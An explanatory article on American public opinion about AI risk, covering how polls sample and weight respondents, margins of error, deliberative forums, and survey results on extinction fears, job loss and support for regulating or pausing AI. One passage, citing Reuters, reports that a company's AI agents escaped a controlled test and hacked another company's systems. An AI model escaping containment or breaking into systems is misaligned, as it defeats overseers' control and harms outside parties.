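# Public opinion on AI risk and the case for a national or global conversation about it

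## How opinion polls, public agendas and deliberative forums work

Public opinion on AI risk is what the general population thinks about the dangers of artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. Researchers study it mainly through surveys, but also through news coverage, votes, experiments that test messages, and reports from citizens who have met to discuss the subject. Much of the political argument is about whether the public should have a say before companies deploy advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. Deploying a system means making it available for use, either to the public or inside the company that built it, so a developer that uses a new model only for its own research has still deployed it.

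Survey questions about AI cover different dangers, and a respondent may have any of them in mind when a question mentions only "risk". Misuse is people deliberately using AI to harm others, for instance to run frauds, break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct, even if nobody intends harm. This worry is usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle lead to human extinction, so a respondent who reports fearing extinction may be worried about either one. Job loss covers both workers whom AI replaces and young people whom employers never hire. Other harms are already occurring, such as faked sexual images, unfair automated decisions and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

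### How pollsters find their respondents

A pollster can question only a few thousand of a country's adults, so the results depend heavily on how the pollster recruits them. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of payment. The pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

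*Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, carried out a survey about AI in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel by mailing letters to a random selection of addresses from a US Postal Service file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. For the AI survey, Pew invited 5,854 panel members and 5,119 answered, a response rate of 87%. The rate falls to 3% once the people who ignored the first letter or later left the panel are counted too, so even a careful probability sample like this one consists of the small share of randomly selected people who were willing to take part.

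Random sampling is still more accurate than letting people volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against official figures on 28 matters such as voting, health and work. The probability panels missed the official figure by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps, for example, by 16 points. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, because people who take part in civic life are also more willing to answer surveys. This bias matters for polls on any political subject.

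No official figure exists for the share of people who fear AI, so nobody can check an AI poll in this way. The gap between the two kinds of sample may also be smaller for opinions than for food stamps. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, accepts that opt-in polls can match probability polls when the aim is only to measure what all adults think about a topic. Opt-in polls are less accurate for young adults and for rare behaviours and beliefs, partly because of bogus respondents, who click through as fast as possible for the reward and tend to pick answers like "yes" or "approve". (Honest respondents can show something similar called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.) Bogus answers distort rare views most in proportion to their true size. If 5% of a sample is bogus and always answers yes, a view held by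 half the population would come out at 52.5%, which hardly matters, but a view held by 2% would come out at 6.9%, more than three times too high.

Estimates of how many of these answers now come from AI differ widely. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites a study of several panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases, and in 41% in one panel. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written, compared with 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific paid for that study, and its detection tool is closed to outside researchers, so the low figure deserves some caution. Neither estimate applies much to panels like Pew's, which people can join only by invitation.

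### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters use weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others'. Suppose graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of the population. The pollster multiplies each graduate's answer by 0.7 (35 divided by 50) and everyone else's by 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 60% of graduates and 40% of the others agree with a statement, the raw result is 50% and the weighted result is 47%. Real surveys weight for many characteristics at once. Pew Research Center typically uses 12, according to its *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Weighting can correct only the imbalances that a pollster knows about and can measure. If people who are curious about technology answer surveys more readily than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education will still leave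 them overrepresented.

The "plus or minus 3 points" that accompanies many polls is the margin of sampling error. It measures how far a result is likely to stray from the truth merely because the pollster questioned a sample and left everyone else out. If a share *p* of the population agrees with a statement, the results of repeated random samples of *n* people scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of them land within 1.96 standard deviations. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when opinion splits evenly, where it equals 0.25, and pollsters usually report that worst case. For 1,000 respondents the margin is therefore

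1.96 × √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

If 58% of such a sample agrees, the share of the whole population that agrees is probably between about 55% and 61%. In about one poll in 20, the population's share will fall outside the range calculated this way.

Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a pollster who wants to halve it must question four times as many people. Subgroups have wider margins than the whole sample. For 200 people within a poll of 1,000, the margin is 6.9 points, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. A comparison of two separate polls carries the sampling error of both. With 1,000 respondents in each, the margin on the change is 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points, so a 3-point rise in worry about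 AI from one year to the next could easily be chance.

Weighting also widens the margin. For Pew's 5,119 respondents, the formula for a simple random sample gives 1.4 points, but Gottfried and colleagues report 1.6, the margin for a simple random sample of about 3,750 people. Opt-in polls have no proper basis for this calculation because nobody knows any respondent's chance of selection. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which looks the same but rests on assumptions that AAPOR warns may be hard to validate.

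Sampling error is also only one of four kinds of polling error that Pew Research Center lists. Noncoverage error arises when some people had no chance of selection, nonresponse error when those who decline differ from those who answer, and measurement error when respondents misunderstand a question or misreport their views. Several studies put the average total error at about twice what the published margin implies. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, G. Elliott Morris compared 10,443 US general-election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Election polls must guess who will vote, which issue polls don't have to do. Even so, a sensible reader of an AI poll of 1,000 people would allow about 6 points either way. That much error is a serious problem when opinion is close to even,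 but a small one when 75% of people give the same answer.

### Instant opinions, salience and considered judgement

Even a perfect sample can mislead if people had no view until the interviewer asked for one. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, and a third of them gave a firm opinion (University of Cincinnati news item, *Vanity Fair*, 2019). *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that British respondents also judge non-existent policies. People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to do so, while those who actually knew more about politics were less likely to. Respondents worked out what the question probably meant and answered in light of their party loyalties and current debates, rather than at random. People asked about "licensing frontier models" may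 well be doing the same.

Researchers have long disagreed about how far this undermines polls. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no meaningful beliefs even on prominent issues and pick answers almost at random. Others replied that people hold stable attitudes that survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, took a position between the two. They drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment, including any that the questionnaire or the news has just raised. If so, an answer about AI is evidence of what people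 readily think of when asked, but weaker evidence of a settled preference that will survive an opponent's argument.

Salience is how much weight a person gives an issue compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Two people may both want strict limits on AI, while one would change her vote over it and the other rarely thinks about it. Both would give the same answer if asked only whether they support or oppose such limits. To measure salience, pollsters ask people to rank issues or to name the country's most important problem without choosing from a list.

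The news media seem to have the most influence over salience. Agenda setting is the influence of news and social media on which issues people think about. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about", as quoted in *Agenda Setting Theory*. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea and gave it its first empirical support in 1972. The government's agenda, the set of problems that officials are seriously attending to, is separate from the public's, and an issue can rise on one well before it rises on the other. Much of agenda setting now depends on amplification, the spread of a message beyond its first audience through sharing, feed ranking, news coverage or payment.

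A considered judgement is the view someone reaches after learning about an issue and hearing the arguments on each side. Most people have little reason to form one, because one vote among millions will almost never decide anything and it makes sense to spend the time on something else. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. A considered judgement can differ sharply from a first reaction. *Strategies of Public Consultation* (Fishkin, 2006) describes a group of Americans who at first wanted to cut foreign aid. Only 18% of them knew that aid took 1% or less of the federal budget. After a weekend of briefing and discussion, 64% knew it, and a majority wanted to spend more on aid.

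That group was a mini-public, which is chosen by lot to resemble the population, learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its views. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample first answers a questionnaire, then receives balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups with trained moderators and puts questions to rival experts and politicians. Everyone then answers the same questionnaire again, and researchers compare the changes with those in a control group that did not take part. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide, and describe them as slow, costly and hard to scale. They are also small. A random sample of 100 members has a margin of error of 9.8 points,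 so a 55 to 45 vote in an assembly of that size is weak evidence of how the whole country would divide after the same discussions, which it has not had. *Considered Opinions*, a study of Deliberative Polls in Britain, distinguishes what the public actually thinks from what it would think with more thought and information, and politicians still face the first at elections.

### Four meanings of "a national or global conversation"

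People who call for a conversation about AI can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may not support another.

Open public debate is the loosest form of public conversation. Anyone can speak, through newspapers, social media, protests, union meetings or election campaigns, and nobody selects the participants or decides when it ends. It can move an issue up the agenda, but it produces no agreed statement of what the public wants, and people who feel most strongly or can pay to reach a larger audience are heard more.

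In a government consultation, officials publish a question or a draft rule, invite responses and keep the decision for themselves. Usually anyone may reply, which creates two problems that Fishkin identifies: the people who respond are unlike those who don't, and organised groups can flood the process and pass for the public. When *Time* magazine invited votes for the person of the century, Turks organised and put Atatürk far ahead in every category, including greatest entertainer. A consultation is good at collecting objections and expert knowledge that officials lack, but it is a mistake to count the replies for and against as if they were a poll.

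A conversation can also mean a mini-public, whose members are chosen by lot from one country or many. Selection by lot makes capture much harder, because nobody can volunteer. Fishkin argues that the Deliberative Poll is the only method in practical use that is both representative and thoughtful, and that citizens' juries of 12 or 18 people are too small to be representative. He invented the Deliberative Poll and holds its trademark, so he is not a neutral judge, but his point about size is sound. Whether a government must act on the result, or even reply to it, depends on what it promised beforehand.

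Finally, in talks between governments, diplomats and officials negotiate common rules, perhaps a treaty that limits AI development and allows inspections to check compliance. Of the four, only these talks can produce agreements that bind states to one another. Citizens take part only through their own governments, which in much of the world they cannot vote out.

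## What Americans say about the dangers of AI

### Human extinction

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer think it probably will. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac draws a probability sample by dialling random phone numbers.

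Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could sensibly answer that question by saying they were very concerned, since few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. The 73% therefore includes both people who expect extinction and people who think it very unlikely but too terrible to ignore.

In two other polls, people rated the size of the risk. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But "fear" is a strong word for people who chose "moderate", which could mean anything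 from a few per cent to even odds. Without that group, the total is 37%. The 17% may also be too high. If 5% of an online sample were bogus respondents who always picked the most alarming answer, the poll would show 17% choosing it when only 12.6% of genuine respondents did.

The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, though nearly all of that group left AI out of their top two political issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Wording probably doesn't fully explain why 27% is so much lower than 73%, because this poll also took place before warnings about AI filled the news in September and excluded adults who are not registered to vote. Still, it would be wrong to claim from any of these polls that "three-quarters of Americans think AI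 will kill us".

Some people may also use a question about survival to express a more general unease. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title, reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March. Asked "How concerned are you about AI", with no danger specified, 80% were concerned and 38% were very concerned. Six months later, the same share were very concerned about human survival. The match could be a coincidence, but it fits Zaller and Feldman's argument that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, including ones the question is not about.

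The online polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race". About 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

### Misuse, loss of control and more ordinary harms

Quinnipiac then asked people in September whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) doing so. Misuse by humans was the greater concern for 52%, and loss of control over AI agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

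More people chose misuse even though the news at the time was largely about loss of control. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. One plausible reason misuse still led is that everyone has experience of people misusing technology, while very few have seen a machine do damage on its own. The 52% who chose misuse do not necessarily dismiss loss of control. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

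Politicians who quote the 73% should keep in mind that many of those people may mainly want protection from criminals and hostile governments. A rule that keeps dangerous tools away from those groups would do little about an AI system that nobody can control.

Most other surveys ask about each danger separately, which shows how many people expect a given harm but not which one they would most want to prevent. The longest list is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed an online panel that it treats as a probability sample. It asked "what type of impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have" on 13 areas over the next 10 years. Some 1,330 adults answered for seven areas between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,320 answered for the other six between 16 June and 19 July, so small differences between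 spring and summer figures mean little. The remaining respondents expected equal amounts of good and bad or were not sure.

| Area | Negative impact | Positive impact | Survey wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | Summer |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 12% | Summer |
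| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% | Summer |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | 17% | Spring |
| Creative arts | 43% | 22% | Spring |
| US competition with China | 43% | 5% | Spring |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% | Summer |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | Spring |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | Spring |
| Government services | 31% | 24% | Spring |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Spring |

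Privacy is at the top, and medical research is the only area where optimists outnumber pessimists. The China result is hard to interpret because a "negative impact" on competition with China could mean that the United States falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, and 30% of respondents were not sure.

Other polls find widespread worry about data and security. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on its February survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 71% expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expected it to become more secure. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), a summary of that poll that the station tagged as AI-assisted, reports that 73% saw a high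 risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems and 65% feared significant job losses.

Annenberg's list did not include extinction, so we can't know how it would have ranked. The best indication comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general. Large majorities were concerned about its effects on misinformation (84%), privacy (83%), children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%), while 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons as well as AI. Even with this broader question, about twice as many people worried about misinformation as about extinction. That would fit with people worrying most readily about harms they have already experienced. It doesn't show that they consider extinction less serious than misinformation or a loss of privacy.

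Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs overall than to worry about losing their own. In March, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. But only 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. In the spring, Annenberg asked a slightly broader question, about losing a job or having hours cut because of AI. It found that 29% of all adults were worried, 41% were not worried and 30% were not working, so about four in ten of those with work were worried. Someone who expects fewer jobs may therefore be predicting losses for other people without feeling personally threatened.

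### How opinion has changed since 2023

Pollsters also ask for an overall verdict on AI, and the results vary a good deal with the answer choices. Pew found that 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture. In March, YouGov (2026) found 47% negative, 16% positive and 27% equally mixed. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, 57% called AI bad for society. Negative verdicts outnumber positive ones in all of these surveys, but measuring a change in opinion requires the same pollster to repeat the same question, so the difference between 40% in one survey and 57% in another is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

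Quinnipiac asked three times whether AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points after allowing for weighting. If the 2025 poll had a similar margin, the margin on the change between those two polls would be about 4.7 points. The 11-point rise is well outside that margin, and the later 2-point fall is well within it.

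Most of the increase corresponds to a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, according to figures in the March release. The share expecting more good than harm fell less, from 38% to 34%. Different people answered each time, so individuals may have moved in all directions, but the simplest explanation is that many Americans who had no view of AI in 2025 had formed an unfavourable one a year later. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose even more, from 56% to 70%. Among employed people, the share concerned about their own job becoming obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

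Gallup's polling since 2023 suggests that the rise in concern has not been steady. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The increase since 2025 is sharp, but it only returned the share to about its 2023 level. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because 52% of its respondents chose the middle option. Answers to Gallup's jobs question changed less, with 79% expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that.

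Fear of extinction also fell before it rose. YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults surveyed that November were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, down from 46% in April. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, the trade site MarketingProfs reported. The 10-point drop from April 2023 is too large to be sampling error. Concern rose again after March 2025, according to YouGov (2025). People who had been alarmed in the early months of ChatGPT seem to have calmed down for a while, even as the systems became more capable.

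Annenberg's survey is unusual because 1,241 people answered it in both the spring and the summer of 2026, so the researchers could see whether individuals changed their minds. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative overall effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be chance. Individual answers had a correlation of 0.64 between the two waves, where 1 would mean that they lined up perfectly and 0 that the first answer was no guide to the second. Plenty of respondents shifted, but the correlation shows that they were not picking answers at random, which Converse might have suspected. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area changed more over the same four months, rising from 49% to 61%.

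Headlines about small monthly changes deserve less attention. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September and found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters called this a new high, but the series began only in March, and the 3-point rise is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points for the difference between two polls of that size. Only 11% said the impact was positive, and half were unsure or did not answer.

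Americans may be growing angrier about AI, even those whose forecasts have not changed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August, and 30% said they were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024.

### Age, party and experience of AI

Young adults use AI more than older adults do, but they are more likely to expect it to harm society. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 thought AI would have a negative effect on society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 and over. Annenberg's summer figures were 47% for people under 30 and 30% for people aged 65 and over. Young adults' pessimism seems to be recent. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

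The age gap nearly disappears when pollsters ask people whether they are concerned about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of the youngest generation and 82% of baby boomers said they were. Older people may worry about AI but still expect it to turn out reasonably well, or they may expect to see less of its effects.

Surveys disagree about whether young adults are more pessimistic than older ones about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac found the youngest adults the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Annenberg's results were similar. But in Gallup's survey, 75% of those under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. A CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May also found younger people relatively less likely to expect job losses (CBS News, 2026). The surveys word the question differently, and the smaller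 ones include at most a few hundred young people, so their margins of error are wide. It is safe to say that a large majority of young adults expect AI to reduce jobs, but it is still unclear whether they are more pessimistic about this than older adults.

The political gap in concern about AI causing human extinction has grown since 2023, when it was small. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and the latest figures, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Rutgers results from late 2024 suggest that Democrats used to trust AI more than Republicans did, with 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans confident in AI to act in the public interest.

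The change of president is one likely cause. Donald Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and played down warnings about it, and many voters form their opinions in response to politicians they already support or oppose. These surveys are not enough to test this explanation, because liberals also had other reasons to change their minds in those years, such as the behaviour of the technology companies.

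Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. Quinnipiac found in March that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a similar split, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The gap was only 10 points in the *Politico* poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Pollsters can therefore make the country look more divided by reporting only the "very" answers, or more united by adding in the "somewhat" answers.

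Independents sometimes view AI more negatively than supporters of either party. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,001 registered voters in April and found that 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats.

Americans who use AI heavily view it more favorably overall than those who don't use it, but they are about as worried about its effects on jobs and privacy. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country. Among heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected a negative effect and 29% a positive one. But 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users expected harm to jobs, and 68% and 69%, respectively, expected harm to privacy. Using AI may make people like it more without easing these worries, but the survey cannot establish this, since people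 who dislike AI may avoid using it.

People who say they know more about AI seem to fear it more. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs described, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. These results count against the idea that the public fears AI only because it doesn't understand it. But claiming to know about AI is different from knowing about it, just as interest in politics was different from knowledge of it in Sturgis and Smith's study.

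### The public and the people who build AI

People in the technology industry are about as worried about extinction as the public. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. Fewer of them were undecided, so the share who said they were not concerned was also higher, at 51% against 45%. Most people who have worked in technology have never trained an AI model, though, so this is only a rough guide to the opinions of AI developers.

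Statements from individual developers are hard to compare with polls because they are given as probabilities. Reuters reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 15% could truthfully tell *The Argument* that extinction was unlikely, tell *Politico* that the risk was significant, and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. The 27% of voters who call extinction likely may well be more pessimistic than many of the researchers who warn about it. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both groups for a percentage and a time frame, though many people are not used to expressing their fears that way.

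The public is divided about whether the industry's warnings are sincere. About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing, The Express Tribune reports. But two weeks later, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had not much trust or none in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% said they had a lot.

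## Support for regulating, slowing or stopping AI, and how question wording changes it

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, however pollsters ask the question. Support for stopping its development varies much more from poll to poll. In recent polls, between 21% and 82% of respondents backed some kind of pause or ban on the most powerful systems. The range is so wide mainly because pollsters offered respondents different alternatives.

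### More regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to its spring survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little. So did 43% of the respondents who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country. This group was only 7% of the sample, about 90 people, so the 43% could be off by 10 points, but it suggests that some people who are optimistic about AI want more regulation.

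Other pollsters get higher figures. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much AI should be regulated, 75% said more (48% much more and 27% somewhat more). TechSpot reports that 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The wording of the middle answer may explain some of the 10-point gap between YouGov and Annenberg. In Annenberg's poll, 26% said the government has done "about the right amount", which is an easy answer for someone who hasn't followed the subject. YouGov's middle answer was "no change in regulation", which only 9% chose, while 11% said they were not sure.

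The highest figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, in which 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. The word "guardrails" is appealing but doesn't specify any rules, so this result is weak evidence of which rules people would accept. Quinnipiac next asked about a more specific policy, requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour and 9% against.

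In a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters in May, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

### The pace of development

In a survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey from 24 to 28 September using a probability sample.

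Polls from earlier in the year found similar results. In a survey for *The Economist* that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was developing too quickly, 22% about right and 1% too slowly. A Fox News poll that asked about the "use" of AI rather than its development found about 60%, 30% and 6% for the same three views. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people online in March, found a slightly lower 57% saying too fast, 26% about right and 2% too slow. The other 15% chose "not sure". Without them, the share saying "too fast" is 57 out of 85, or 67%. The same calculation for AP-NORC gives 65%, so the apparent gap between the two polls is mostly due to how many people gave no opinion.

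People who say AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want research slowed. A parent may want schools to catch up, and a truck driver may want help finding another trade. To find out whether people want slower research, pollsters have to ask about it directly.

Quinnipiac's September poll gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Of the respondents, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News, which published its own poll less than two weeks earlier, similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

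### Stopping and slowing down

Other pollsters asked about a halt without offering a slowdown, and most of them found majorities in favour.

The longest set of questions comes from the AI Policy Institute, a US group that researches and polls on advanced AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 1,004 likely voters online in February. Its *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording. According to Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence altogether.

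Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) covers 1,509 adults surveyed a year earlier. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The survey's definition of superintelligent AI mentioned scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

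| What respondents chose between | Share backing a halt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Agree or disagree: prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe, and strong public support | 69% | Future of Life Institute |
| Support or oppose: pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | Common Dreams |
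| Support or oppose: a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% | Verasight |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Support or oppose: companies building superintelligent AI | 58% (opposed) | Mousicos |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
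| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

These questions cover different policies. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would take effect at once, while a ban on superintelligence would let companies continue for a while. Still, the two lowest figures come from questions that offered a strong alternative short of a halt.

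There is good support for the claim that most Americans want to slow AI down, but not for the claim that most want a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies at least to slow down. Only 30% wanted them to stop, and an error of 6 points would raise that only to 36%. Just under half chose "slow down", so slowing down has majority support only if people who wanted a stop are counted too. The 30% wanted a stop "until" someone could evaluate safety, and a permanent stop would presumably attract fewer.

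The 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar bill may include many people who would rather slow AI development than pause it. A support-or-oppose question doesn't offer a slowdown as an option, so people who want one will say "support" if they think a pause is closer to what they want than carrying on as before. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% backed the bill and the other 38 points came from the 47% who preferred a slowdown, about four in five of that group would have said yes. That is plausible, but the calculation is rough because the two polls had different samples.

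A change in the news is unlikely to explain the difference between the polls. Data for Progress published its results the day after the resignation that made AI risk a national story, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before then. Quinnipiac's poll came out at the end of the month. If the coverage had any effect, it should have made people more supportive of stopping AI.

### The choice of alternative

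The clearest demonstration of how much the alternative matters comes from within the AI Policy Institute's survey. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints three questions, each of which asks people to choose between two approaches:

- "No regulation" would put all responsibility for illegal activity on the people who use AI models and none on the companies that make them.
- "Regulatory guardrails" would make companies adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
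- A "ban" would make it illegal, for the time being, to build systems more powerful than those in existence, until research had proved that they would be safe.

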